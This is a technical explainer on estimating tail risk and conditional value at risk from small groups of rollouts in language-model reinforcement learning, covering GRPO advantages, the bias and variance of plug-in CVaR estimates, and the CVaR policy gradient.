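# Estimating tail risk and CVaR from small groups of rollouts in language-model reinforcement learning

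## What is tail risk for a single prompt, and why do trainers see so few rollouts of it?

During the reinforcement learning stage of training, a language model answers a prompt several times, a grader scores the answers, and the trainer changes the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely. The grader may be a second model that imitates human preferences, or a mechanical check such as software tests; Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers both. The standard method maximises the average score. Some trainers care more about the worst answers, because a coding agent that deletes a database once in a thousand runs can do more harm than the other 999 runs do good. To improve the worst answers, they need to know how bad these are and what produces them, but they typically have only 4 to 64 samples per prompt.

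The policy is the model treated as a probability distribution over responses. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy, or one complete episode if the model acts as an agent with tools. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, sample with settings that leave the model's own probabilities unchanged, so the rollouts come from the distribution the training formula assumes. The reward is the number the grader gives a rollout. Rollouts for the same prompt differ because the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, so each prompt has its own distribution of rewards. Tail risk for a single prompt concerns the lower end of that distribution.

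### How rewards become a policy update

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy assigns to rollout y when the prompt is x, and R(y) for the reward. The trainer wants to raise the expected reward but usually cannot differentiate the reward itself, since a test suite has no gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The way round this is to differentiate the probabilities. Because ∇π = π·∇log π, the gradient of the expected reward is itself an expectation, which sampling can approximate:

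∇E[R] = E[ R(y) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

This is the score-function gradient. The factor ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes rollout y more likely, and the reward scales the update in that direction. The estimate includes only sampled rollouts, so a failure that was never sampled contributes no term of its own.

The raw formula is very noisy, so trainers subtract a baseline, an estimate of the prompt's usual reward, from each rollout's reward. They weight the rollout by the difference, called the advantage. A positive advantage raises the rollout's probability, and a negative one lowers it. If the baseline does not depend on the rollout, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one and so ∇log π averages to zero.

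Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard algorithm, takes its baseline from a value model, an additional copy of the network that learns to predict the reward still to come at each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Lambert traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, dispenses with this copy. That saves memory, and it spares the trainer a component for which, in his account, research has not established best practices. GRPO instead samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. In the notation of Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, the advantage of rollout i is

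A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ_r + δ)

where r̄ is the mean reward of the group, σ_r its standard deviation, and δ a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the three successes get an advantage of about +0.58 each and the failure gets −1.73. Every token of a rollout shares the rollout's advantage. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping rule, which stops an update from moving a probability too far, but the rule has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling.

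The group mean is a rough but defensible substitute for a value model. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an algorithm that has access to the true value function. Their guarantee covers the average reward but not the tail of the reward distribution.

If all G rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that step. For a pass-or-fail task with success rate s, this happens with probability s^G + (1−s)^G (*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, 2026), which is 43% at s = 0.9 and G = 8. Many current recipes discard such groups. Mehta and Chen do so and also skip the division by the standard deviation, so their advantage is r_i − r̄. The training pipeline for *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, replaces such groups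 with other prompts.

### Why groups stay small

Most training reports from late 2025 and 2026 use 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt. The figures in the table below come from *ZGCM-1* and four other reports: *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), both on Nvidia models; *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on olympiad mathematics; and *Maco-RL* (2026), on agents.

| Training run | Prompts per update | Rollouts per prompt | Limit on one rollout |
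|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 128 | 16 | 49K tokens |
| *ZGCM-1*, smaller setting | 24 | 16 | 65,536 new tokens |
| *ZGCM-1*, larger setting | 384 | 8 | 65,536 new tokens |
| *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* | 128 | 16 | 131,072 tokens |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, general stage | 512 | 16 | 80K, later 128K tokens |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, agent stage | 64 | 16 | 2 hours |
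| *Maco-RL*, software tasks | 32 | 8 | 150 steps or 1 hour |

Training for agents tends to use smaller groups of rollouts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, says groups of 4 to 8 are typical because each episode takes many passes through the model. *SWE-growth* (2026) trained its coding agents with groups of 4 and found only modest further gains in a test with groups of 8.

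Trainers use small groups mainly because generating rollouts is slow and expensive. Jiang and colleagues found that it took at least half of GRPO's running time on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Beyond a certain batch size, the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rollouts. The share is larger for agents. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) profiled agent training with groups of 8 and attributed over 70% of the total time to rollouts. Three quarters of the episodes finished in the first 30% of the rollout stage, and much of the hardware was then idle until a few slow episodes ended. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a group of 8 multiplies the cost of collecting rollouts by eight, and at industrial prices methods that need large groups are impractical without special engineering.

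The number of rollouts per update is the number of prompts times the group size, so under any fixed budget, larger groups mean fewer prompts. The experiments in *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* (2026) use 64 rollouts per step, which is enough for sixteen prompts with 4 rollouts each or one prompt with 64. Zhou and colleagues derive a best group size from this kind of trade-off and find that it depends on the training data and the model's architecture, but not on the total training budget. They again optimise average performance, so a trainer who follows their rule has no reason to expect groups large enough to show the tail.

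Small groups can miss rare successes just as they can miss rare catastrophes, and there is some evidence about the successes. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares groups of 4, 8 and 16 in training a small model, which after training solves a little under half of the problems across five benchmarks at the first attempt. Going from 4 to 16 raised accuracy by 0.37 percentage points when the model had one attempt, and by 1.93 points when the score was the best of 32 attempts. The paper's explanation is that a larger group more often contains at least one correct answer to a difficult problem, which the model can then learn from. The bigger gain over 32 attempts is consistent with progress on problems the model seldom solves, though the benchmark totals do not isolate those problems. The figures are only indicative, because the comparison used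 one model and one random seed, and the runs with larger groups also consumed more data.

Some trainers no longer give every prompt the same number of rollouts, which can make tail risk harder to estimate. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* assigns 16 rollouts to tasks that the model failed in every recent trial, 8 to tasks with mixed outcomes and 5 to tasks that it always solved. Jiang and colleagues start with a few rollouts for each prompt and then add more where the rewards vary most. Both rules are sensible for raising the success rate, but they will nearly always give the fewest rollouts to a prompt on which the model does well 999 times in 1,000 and does something terrible once, because that prompt will look solved.

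### The α-quantile and CVaR

To speak of "the worst outcomes" precisely, a trainer first chooses a tail level α, the fraction of outcomes to worry about, for example 0.05. The α-quantile, known in finance as value at risk, is the reward that separates this fraction from the rest. Formally it is the smallest z for which at least a fraction α of the outcomes are at or below z:

ν_α = inf{ z : P(R ≤ z) ≥ α }

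The quantile marks where the tail begins and carries no information about how bad things get inside it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) supplies this as the average reward over the worst α fraction. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, write it as a conditional mean, E[R | R ≤ ν_α], and assume for the purpose that the reward is continuous, so that no single value has positive probability. A definition that works for every reward averages the quantiles themselves:

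CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α ν_u du

In words: line up all outcomes from worst to best, cut off the line once it holds a probability of exactly α, and average what lies before the cut. There is an equivalent form due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, whose paper of 2000 Tamar and colleagues cite for the measure. For rewards it is a maximum over a threshold c:

CVaR_α(R) = max over c of { c − (1/α) · E[max(c − R, 0)] }

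The expectation on the right is the average shortfall below c. Raising c slightly adds the same amount to the first term, but it also increases the shortfall of every outcome below c, which subtracts P(R < c)/α times that amount. For a continuous reward, the two effects balance when P(R < c) = α, so c is the α-quantile ν_α. Substituting ν_α for c turns the bracket into ν_α − (ν_α − E[R | R ≤ ν_α]), which is the conditional mean again. This form is useful because, once c is fixed, it involves only an ordinary expectation.

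Language-model rewards often take only a few values, and the conditional mean then gives the wrong CVaR. Mehta and Chen, for example, reward a coding rollout only if it passes every hidden test. Consider a prompt on which the policy loses 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gets 0, and let α be 0.05. Only 1% of outcomes are at −100, so the 5% quantile is 0. Every outcome satisfies R ≤ 0, so the conditional mean is the plain average, −1. Changing the condition to R < 0 selects only the outcomes at −100 and gives −100, which is also wrong. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 1% that lose 100 and a further 4% that get 0, so their average is −20. The integral gives this value because it includes only as many of the outcomes at zero as it needs to fill the 5%. The threshold form also gives −20.

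With a pass-or-fail reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a prompt with failure rate q has a CVaR of 1 − q/α when q is below α, and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.05, CVaR is 0 for a prompt the model solves 50% of the time, 0 for one it solves 94% of the time, and 0.6 for one it solves 98% of the time.

### Two running examples

Two reward distributions are simple enough for exact calculation and differ in the shape of their lower tails. The first is smooth and uniform on [0,1], as a finely graded score might be. Its α-quantile is α and its CVaR is α/2. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of rollouts average 0.025, compared with 0.5 for all rollouts. This distribution has no sudden drop in reward, so the second-worst outcomes are similar to the worst.

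In the second example a catastrophe costs L with probability p, and otherwise the reward is 0. Its CVaR is

−L · min(1, p/α)

If p is at least α, the whole tail is catastrophes and its average is −L. If p is smaller, catastrophes make up only a share p/α of the tail. Mehta and Chen's training data contain a milder version of this case. Their tool-use agent's reward is the share of requirements it meets, but the reward drops to zero or below if the agent causes an unrequested side effect or changes something that must stay as it is.

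As long as p is below α, the CVaR of the bare catastrophe example is the mean, −pL, divided by α, so maximising one maximises the other. The two objectives can favour different policies when the policies also differ in their ordinary reward. For example, a policy that gets −100 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise has a mean of −0.1 and a CVaR of −2 at α = 0.05. A policy that gets −100 with probability 0.005 and 1 otherwise has a better mean, 0.495, but a worse CVaR, −9.1.

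A trainer can act on this difference only if catastrophes appear in the sample. A group of G independent rollouts contains at least one catastrophe with probability 1 − (1−p)^G, which gives the following values.

| Catastrophe probability p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 27.5% | 47.4% |
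| 0.05 | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 80.6% | 96.2% |

At the common group size of 16, more than 98 groups in 100 do not include a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe. If the policy never fails in any other way, all the rewards in those groups are identical and the prompt looks safe. The last row also applies to the smooth example, where it gives the chance that a group includes any rollout from the worst 5%. With 8 rollouts, two groups in three have none. On average, a group holds αG rollouts from the tail, which is 0.4 at G = 8 and 3.2 at G = 64. Averages computed from so few tail rollouts are biased as well as noisy.

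A batch contains more than one group, so it is more likely than a single group to include a catastrophe. If every prompt carried the same one-in-a-thousand risk, an update with 8,192 rollouts, as in the general stage of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, would include about eight catastrophes. They would nearly always fall in different groups, and about 500 of the 512 prompts would have none. *Maco-RL* uses 256 agent episodes per update, so fewer than one update in four would include a catastrophe. Pooling the tail across prompts uses these scattered cases, but it changes the quantity the trainer estimates.

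## How wrong is a tail average computed from 4 to 64 rollouts?

The plug-in estimator of CVaR treats the G sampled rewards in a group as the whole distribution, each with probability 1/G, and averages the worst fraction α of them. At the group sizes that language-model trainers use, it makes the tail look better than it is on average, and its estimates vary widely from group to group. Both errors depend on αG, the average number of tail rollouts in a group, and on the shape of the reward distribution near the α-quantile.

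### Building the estimate

Sort the rewards from worst to best and call them R_(1), R_(2), …, R_(G). The tail has room for αG rollouts, which is rarely a whole number. So count the worst rollouts in full until no further whole one fits, count the next one only for the fraction that still fits, and divide the total by αG. If m is αG rounded down, this gives

estimate = [ R_(1) + … + R_(m) + (αG − m) · R_(m+1) ] / (αG)

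Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this formula for losses, where the worst outcomes are the largest. The threshold form of CVaR leads to the same number. Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, define the empirical CVaR that way, with a sample average in place of the expectation. For rewards it reads

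estimate = max over c of { c − (1/(αG)) · Σ max(c − R_i, 0) }

The plug-in estimate of the 5% CVaR (α = 0.05) averages the lowest 5% of rewards in a group. In a group of 64, that is 3.2 rollouts. The three lowest rewards count fully and the fourth counts for 0.2, so the first three each have a weight of 31% and the fourth has 6%. In a group of 32, the lowest reward has a weight of 62.5% and the second-lowest has 37.5%. In a group of 20 or fewer, each rollout makes up at least 5% of the sample, so the estimate is the lowest reward.

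In such groups, the exact value of α doesn't affect the estimate. With 16 rollouts, the estimates for the worst 5%, 1% and 0.1% of outcomes all equal the lowest reward in the group. How much of the tail this minimum represents depends on the reward distribution. If rewards are uniform on [0,1], the minimum of 16 equals, on average, the mean of the worst 12% of outcomes, and the minimum of 4 equals the mean of the worst 40%. With a single rollout, the estimate is that rollout's reward, which on average is the ordinary mean.

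Formulas designed for large samples can be badly wrong for groups this small. *Non-asymptotic bounds for stochastic optimization with biased noisy gradient oracles* (Bhavsar and Prashanth, 2020) gives a well-known variant that adds up all outcomes at or beyond an estimated quantile and divides by αG, without adjusting the last outcome's weight so that the weights total αG. Converted to rewards and applied to 16 rollouts at α = 0.05, it adds the two lowest rewards and divides by 0.8. If those rewards are 0.4 and 0.5, the tail average comes out at 1.125, which is higher than either. With thousands of samples, including one extra outcome changes the result very little.

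### Why the estimate is optimistic on average

The threshold form gives a short proof. For any fixed c, the expression in braces is an ordinary average over the sampled rollouts, so its expectation equals the same expression for the true distribution. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on preference learning, uses this fact to show that the estimate has no bias if c is the true quantile. But a trainer does not know the true quantile. The plug-in estimator instead picks whichever c gives the highest value on the sample at hand, and in every group that value is at least as high as the one at the true quantile ν_α. Averaging over groups preserves the inequality:

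E[ max over c of {sample expression at c} ] ≥ E[ sample expression at ν_α ] = CVaR_α(R)

The expected estimate is therefore never below the true CVaR, for any reward distribution or group size. Levy and colleagues prove the corresponding result for losses, where the estimate is too low on average, and extend it to a wider family of worst-case objectives. The inequality holds for the average over many groups, but the estimate from a single group can be too low when the group contains a catastrophe that is much rarer in the full distribution than in the sample. The choice of threshold also biases the gradient, as Tamar and colleagues point out for their own estimator.

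*Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) calls the plug-in estimate "biased, but consistent", meaning that it converges to the true CVaR as the sample grows. Consistency does not help when groups stay at 16 rollouts, because longer training adds groups without making them larger. Averaging the estimates from many groups reduces the scatter but not the bias. If all 512 prompts in an update of the general stage of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* had uniformly distributed rewards, the average of the 512 estimates would be about 0.059, with a standard error of 0.002, while the true CVaR would be 0.025.

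### How large the bias is

The bias is easier to measure if each rollout is described by its percentile in the true distribution instead of by its reward. True CVaR weights all percentiles below α equally and gives the rest no weight. The plug-in estimator only approximates this, since the worst rollouts in a small group may come from well above the α-quantile. Levy and colleagues work out the average weight that the estimator puts on each percentile and call the result a "soft step function", in which the weight declines gradually around α instead of dropping sharply to zero. At α = 0.05 and G = 16, 56% of the weight falls on the worst 5% of outcomes and 44% on better ones. At G = 64, the split is 78% to 22%. These shares are the same for every reward distribution, but the resulting bias depends on how much better the outcomes just above α are than the outcomes below it.

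In the uniform example, the difference is small. The i-th lowest of G uniform rewards averages i/(G+1), so the minimum of 4 averages 1/5 and the minimum of 16 averages 1/17. For 64 rollouts, the expected estimate is (1 + 2 + 3 + 0.2·4)/(3.2·65) ≈ 0.033. The true value is 0.025.

The error is much larger in the catastrophe example with p = α = 0.05. The true CVaR is −L, but the outcomes just above the worst 5% have reward 0. If K is the number of catastrophes in the group, the estimate is −L · min(1, K/(αG)). In a group of 16, the estimate is −L if there is any catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so it averages 56% of the true loss. In a group of 64, one catastrophe gives 31% of L, two give 63%, three give 94%, and four or more give all of it, for an average of 78%.

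The table gives the exact average and standard deviation of the estimate in both examples at α = 0.05.

| G | αG | Uniform: average estimate (true value 0.025) | Uniform: standard deviation | Catastrophe, p = 0.05: average share of L recovered (true value 100%) | Catastrophe: standard deviation, as a share of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.163 | 19% | 39% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 34% | 47% |
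| 16 | 0.8 | 0.059 | 0.055 | 56% | 50% |
| 32 | 1.6 | 0.042 | 0.031 | 68% | 37% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.033 | 0.019 | 78% | 28% |

The plug-in estimator falls short in the catastrophe example partly because some groups contain no catastrophes and partly because others contain too few to fill the tail. We can separate the two effects using a result from *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) about an estimator that averages the samples beyond a threshold fixed in advance and returns zero if there are none. Its bias is the true tail mean times the probability that no sample crosses the threshold. With any threshold between −L and 0, this fixed-threshold estimator recovers 96% of the loss at G = 64, so empty groups account for 4 of the 22 missing percentage points. The other 18 arise because the plug-in estimator fills its tail with ordinary rollouts when a group has some catastrophes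 but fewer than 3.2.

Levy and colleagues prove general limits on the bias. If losses lie within a range of width B, the bias of a batch of n samples is at most

B · min(1, 3/√(αn))

At α = 0.05 this bound is uninformative for groups of up to 180 rollouts, because 3/√(αn) is then at least 1. It does show that the bias shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the expected number of tail samples. The same paper proves that no better rate is possible without further assumptions, using a yes-or-no loss that occurs with probability exactly α, as in the catastrophe example above. For that example, a normal approximation to the binomial gives a bias of about 0.4 · L · √((1−α)/(αG)), which is 43% of L at G = 16 and 22% at G = 64, close to the exact values. Halving the bias therefore takes four times as many rollouts. Bringing it down to 10% of L takes about 300 rollouts for the prompt,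 and 5% takes about 1,200.

The bias shrinks faster with n when rewards are smoother. If the quantile function, which maps u to ν_u, is Lipschitz with constant M, meaning its slope never exceeds M, the bias is at most M/(n+1) for every α. For uniform rewards M is 1, and at the sizes in the table the actual bias is between half and just under nine-tenths of this bound. Levy and colleagues add that for CVaR the slope needs to be bounded only near the α-quantile, which means the reward must have positive density there.

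Pass-or-fail rewards violate this condition if the failure rate is close to α, since the quantile function then jumps near the point where the tail is cut off. The bias is much smaller when the failure rate is further from α. With 64 rollouts, the estimate understates the true tail loss by 22% when the failure rate is 0.05, but by only 2% when it is 0.1 and 0.6% when it is 0.01. A trainer cannot count on avoiding failure rates near α, because a rate that falls from 0.2 to 0.01 during training passes through 0.05 on the way.

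### The finding that batches of ten suffice

Levy and colleagues also report experiments in which the error from using small batches became negligible even at a batch size of 10. They trained linear classifiers on neural-network features with the logarithmic loss, a continuous measure of how much probability the classifier gives to the right answer. They minimised CVaR at α = 0.1 on ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and at α = 0.02 on a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits and 600 typed ones. Each update used the gradient of the plug-in CVaR of a random batch. For a batch of 10, αn was 1 on ImageNet and 0.2 on the digits, so only the worst example in the batch counted. On ImageNet, batches of 10 still brought the CVaR to within 2% of the best value found, but they needed 20 passes through the data, compared with 10 for batches of 50.

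The trained classifier's error was negligible, but the estimates themselves were far off. In a separate test on the final classifiers, Levy and colleagues compared the average CVaR over small batches with the CVaR over the full data. The bias was large at small batch sizes and, for CVaR, fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the batch size. Training succeeded because classifiers that minimise the biased objective also came close to minimising the true one. This may be because the bias is nearly the same for all classifiers, though the paper leaves that question for future work. A constant bias shifts the objective without moving its optimum.

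Even in these experiments, the smallest batches had some effect. On new data from the digits task, classifiers trained with batches of 10 performed more like classifiers trained on the average loss. Levy and colleagues expected this because with a batch of one, the method is ordinary average-loss training.

When catastrophes are rare, the bias is unlikely to be constant, because it depends on the catastrophe probability, which the trainer is trying to change. Suppose policy A loses 100 with probability 0.05, policy B loses 70 with probability 0.2, and both get 0 otherwise. At α = 0.05 their CVaRs are −100 and −70, so a risk-averse trainer should prefer B. With groups of 16, however, the estimates average −56 for A and −68 for B, so the trainer would choose A. Collecting more groups of 16 would only make the trainer more confident in this wrong choice. With groups of 64, the averages are −78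 and −70, which restores the correct order.

The classifier experiments also had much more tail data than a prompt with a rare catastrophe provides. ImageNet at α = 0.1 has a tail of 120,000 photographs, and about two-thirds of batches of 10 contain at least one of them. The typed digits make up only 1% of their dataset, but the training budget of 300 passes allowed about 180,000 appearances of them. At 16 rollouts per visit, a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe appears on average once in about 60 visits to its prompt. Each batch in the classifier experiments was also drawn from the entire dataset, so the tail covered all examples, whereas a group of rollouts provides information about only one prompt.

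### Catastrophes much rarer than α

When p is far below α, the bias can almost disappear. The true CVaR is then −Lp/α, and a group with K catastrophes gives the estimate −L · K/(αG) as long as K is no more than αG. If no group exceeded that limit, the estimate would be unbiased, because K averages pG. The bias comes only from groups with more than αG catastrophes, where the estimate stops at −L. For p = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the average estimate understates the true tail loss by 9% at G = 20, 6% at G = 32 and 0.6% at G = 64. For p = 0.001, it understates the loss by no more than 1% at any of these sizes.

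This argument requires αG to be at least 1. In a smaller group, a single catastrophe would have to contribute −L/(αG) for the estimate to be correct on average. That is worse than −L, and the estimate cannot go below the lowest reward in the sample. The average estimate is therefore only about αG times the true value, or 20% of it at G = 4, 40% at G = 8 and 80% at G = 16.

Even where the average is right, the individual estimates are nearly useless. K has a mean of pG and a variance of pG(1−p), so the standard deviation of the estimate relative to its true value is

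√((1−p)/(pG)) ≈ 1/√(pG)

For p = 0.001 and G = 64, the standard error is about four times the size of the true CVaR, which is −0.02L. About 94 groups in 100 contain no catastrophe and give an estimate of 0, and nearly all the others contain one and give −0.31L, which is 16 times too severe, so no group gives an estimate close to the true value. Reducing the standard error to 50% of the true CVaR requires pG = 4, or 4,000 rollouts of this one prompt, and reducing it to 10% requires 100,000.

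Risk analysts in other fields have the same problem. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, 2021) notes that sample averaging works poorly for very extreme risks because too few samples fall beyond the quantile.

The two faults call for different responses. If p is close to α, averaging over many groups gives a precise but overly optimistic estimate. If p is far below α and αG is at least 1, averaging works if it covers enough rollouts to include a fair number of catastrophes.

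### Where the sample quantile falls

Some methods use the threshold itself, for instance to decide which rollouts belong to the tail. The usual estimate is the lowest sampled reward with at least a fraction α of the sample at or below it. At α = 0.05, this is the lowest reward in a group of up to 20, the second-lowest in a group of 32 and the fourth-lowest in a group of 64.

If the reward is continuous, we can work out, without knowing its distribution, how the true percentile of the i-th lowest of G rewards is distributed. The i-th lowest reward lies below the u-quantile exactly when at least i of the G rewards do, and the number that do is binomial with success probability u. Its percentile therefore has a Beta distribution with parameters i and G + 1 − i. Levy and colleagues build their soft step from this result. The minimum lies below the u-quantile with probability 1 − (1−u)^G.

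With 16 rollouts, the minimum falls between the 0.3rd and 17th percentiles in 90% of groups. Its average position is the 5.9th percentile, close to the intended 5th, but in one group out of 20 this estimate of the 5% threshold lies above the 17th percentile. The fourth-lowest of 64 rollouts varies less, falling between the 2nd and 12th percentiles in 90% of groups, but it still lies above the 5th in six groups out of ten.

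The effect of these errors again depends on the rewards. On the uniform scale, a threshold at the 17th percentile instead of the 5th is off by 0.12. In the catastrophe example with p = 0.05, the threshold estimated from 16 rollouts is −L in 56% of groups and 0 in the other 44%.

### The large-sample variance and its limits

Financial firms estimate CVaR by simulation too, because loss distributions typically have no closed formula but are often possible to simulate, as Hong, Hu and Liu (2014), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*, explain in their review. The standard formula for the variance of the estimate in large samples is

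Var[ max(ν_α − R, 0) ] / (α² G)

The numerator is the variance of the shortfall below the quantile. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) proves, for losses, that the estimation error becomes normal in large samples, with a variance determined by this quantity. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* shows that the formula is exact for any sample size if the threshold c is fixed at the true quantile. Estimating c adds almost no error in a large sample, because the function being maximised is flat at its peak and a small error in c hardly changes its value. In a group of 16, the error in c is larger, so its effect may not be negligible.

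For uniform rewards at α = 0.05, the formula gives standard deviations of 0.016 at G = 64, 0.032 at G = 16 and 0.063 at G = 4. The exact values are 0.019, 0.055 and 0.163. The formula is therefore tolerable at G = 64, but over 40% too low at G = 16 and about 60% too low at G = 4. It also omits the bias, which at G = 4 is larger than the standard deviation.

The formula fails more badly for catastrophes. If p equals α, the quantile is −L and no outcome lies below it, so the shortfall is always zero and the formula gives a standard deviation of zero. The actual standard deviation at G = 64 is 28% of L. The theory breaks down because every threshold c between −L and 0 gives the same CVaR, so the function of c no longer has a single peak. If p is far below α, the formula gives the right variance, but the errors are far from normally distributed. For p = 0.001 and G = 64, the true CVaR plus or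 minus two standard deviations runs from −0.18L to +0.14L, although the estimate can never be positive and is exactly 0 in 94% of groups.

A lack of density at the quantile can slow convergence even when the tail contains plenty of data. *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall* (2016), which uses another name for CVaR, simulates a case where the density falls to zero at the quantile and α = 0.5, so half of all samples belong to the tail. In runs with 100 to a million samples, the large-sample approximation became reasonable for the quantile at moderate sample sizes but required "quite large sample sizes" for the tail average.

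Some results hold at every sample size but are too loose to be useful for a single group. Levy and colleagues bound the variance by 2B²/(αn). Any quantity confined to a range of width B has a variance of at most B²/4, so at α = 0.05 the bound is informative only above 160 rollouts. Bhavsar and Prashanth show that the expected absolute error is at most a constant divided by √n for sub-Gaussian outcomes, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Their starting inequality implies that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/α².

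Knowing the true threshold would remove the bias but not the noise. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* compares dividing by the known tail probability with dividing by the observed share of samples in the tail, and finds that the first estimator is unbiased but has larger variance in large samples. Small groups show a similar trade-off. In the catastrophe example with p = α = 0.05 and G = 16, fixing the threshold at 0 gives an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1.09L, more than twice the plug-in estimate's 0.50L. A single catastrophe then produces an estimate of −1.25L, which is worse than any possible outcome. Despite its bias, the plug-in estimate has the lower root-mean-square error, at 0.66L against 1.09L.

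## What does the CVaR policy gradient become when the tail holds one rollout or none?

At α = 0.05, the standard estimate of the CVaR gradient is zero for every group of up to 20 rollouts, whatever their rewards, so using it with groups of 8 or 16 leaves the policy unchanged. The estimate is zero because the formula compares each bad rollout with the α-quantile, which the trainer has to estimate from the same rollouts.

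### The gradient formula

Tamar and colleagues obtain the formula by differentiating the tail average. Let f(z) be the probability density of the reward under the current policy. For a continuous reward,

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫ z f(z) dz, taken over z ≤ ν_α

A small change in the model's parameters alters the density of rewards below the quantile, and it also moves the quantile. The derivative has one term for each effect:

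∇CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) [ ∫ z ∇f(z) dz + ν_α f(ν_α) ∇ν_α ]

The second term is awkward, since it needs the density at the quantile and the speed at which the quantile moves. But the tail holds a probability of exactly α before and after the change, so ∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(ν_α) ∇ν_α = 0. Substituting for f(ν_α) ∇ν_α removes the awkward term and leaves (1/α) ∫ (z − ν_α) ∇f(z) dz. A trainer cannot compute the density of rewards, but can compute the probability of a rollout, and Tamar and colleagues prove that the same formula holds with the rollout's probability in its place:

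∇CVaR_α(R) = E[ (R − ν_α) · ∇log π(y|x) | R ≤ ν_α ]

The factor ∇log π(y|x) is called the score of the rollout. Its weight, R − ν_α, is never positive, so the update lowers the probability of tail rollouts in proportion to how far their rewards fall below the quantile. Rollouts above the quantile have zero weight and become more likely only because probabilities must sum to one.

The threshold form of CVaR gives the same gradient. With c fixed at ν_α, this form equals a constant plus (1/α) · E[min(R, ν_α)], where the expectation is the ordinary mean of the reward capped at the quantile. *Return Capping* (2025) uses this form to train on all episodes instead of discarding most of them.

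### Why the baseline has to be the quantile

A constant baseline is harmless in the ordinary policy gradient because the score averages to zero over all rollouts. It doesn't average to zero over the tail alone. There its average measures how fast the probability of falling below the current quantile is changing. If a trainer keeps only the tail rollouts and subtracts some other baseline b, the expected update becomes

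∇CVaR_α(R) + (ν_α − b) · E[ ∇log π(y|x) | R ≤ ν_α ]

The extra term disappears for every policy only if b is the quantile. With the capped reward, the baseline can again be chosen freely, because that version keeps all the rollouts.

Leaving out the baseline sets b to zero, and the error can then be arbitrarily large. Tamar and colleagues illustrate this in an appendix with normally distributed rewards of mean θ and standard deviation 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ by one raises every outcome by one, so the true gradient is 1. Without the baseline, the formula gives 1 − 0.8θ, which has the wrong sign once θ exceeds 1.25. (The appendix has the sign of θ reversed, but this doesn't change its conclusion.) The same problem would affect a language model graded between 0 and 1, because all the weights would be positive and the update would make the worst rollouts more likely. More data would not help,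 because the estimator is inconsistent and converges to the wrong value.

A trainer might also select the worst rollouts and then subtract their own mean reward, as group normalisation would. In the normal example, this update has the right direction but only 36% of the right size, or 14% at α = 0.05. It also reinforces rollouts in the milder part of the tail, because subtracting the mean gives them positive weights even though they are among the worst outcomes.

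### The sampled algorithm and its bias

To estimate the gradient from a group, Tamar and colleagues sort the G rewards and take the ⌈αG⌉-th lowest as the quantile ṽ, where ⌈αG⌉ is αG rounded up. Each rollout with a reward at or below ṽ gets the weight (R_i − ṽ)/(αG), and all others get zero. The estimate is the weighted sum of the scores. Luo and Delage (2026) still start from this estimator in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*.

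Tamar and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true gradient as G grows, and that its bias is of order G^(−1/2). Their proof separates two errors. An estimated threshold puts the boundary of the tail in the wrong place, and it also subtracts the wrong baseline from every tail rollout. The boundary error shrinks faster than G^(−1/2), so the bound depends on the baseline error. The main part of that error is at most proportional to

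√((1−α)/(αG)) / f(ν_α)

The bound therefore depends on αG and becomes useless if few rewards lie near the quantile.

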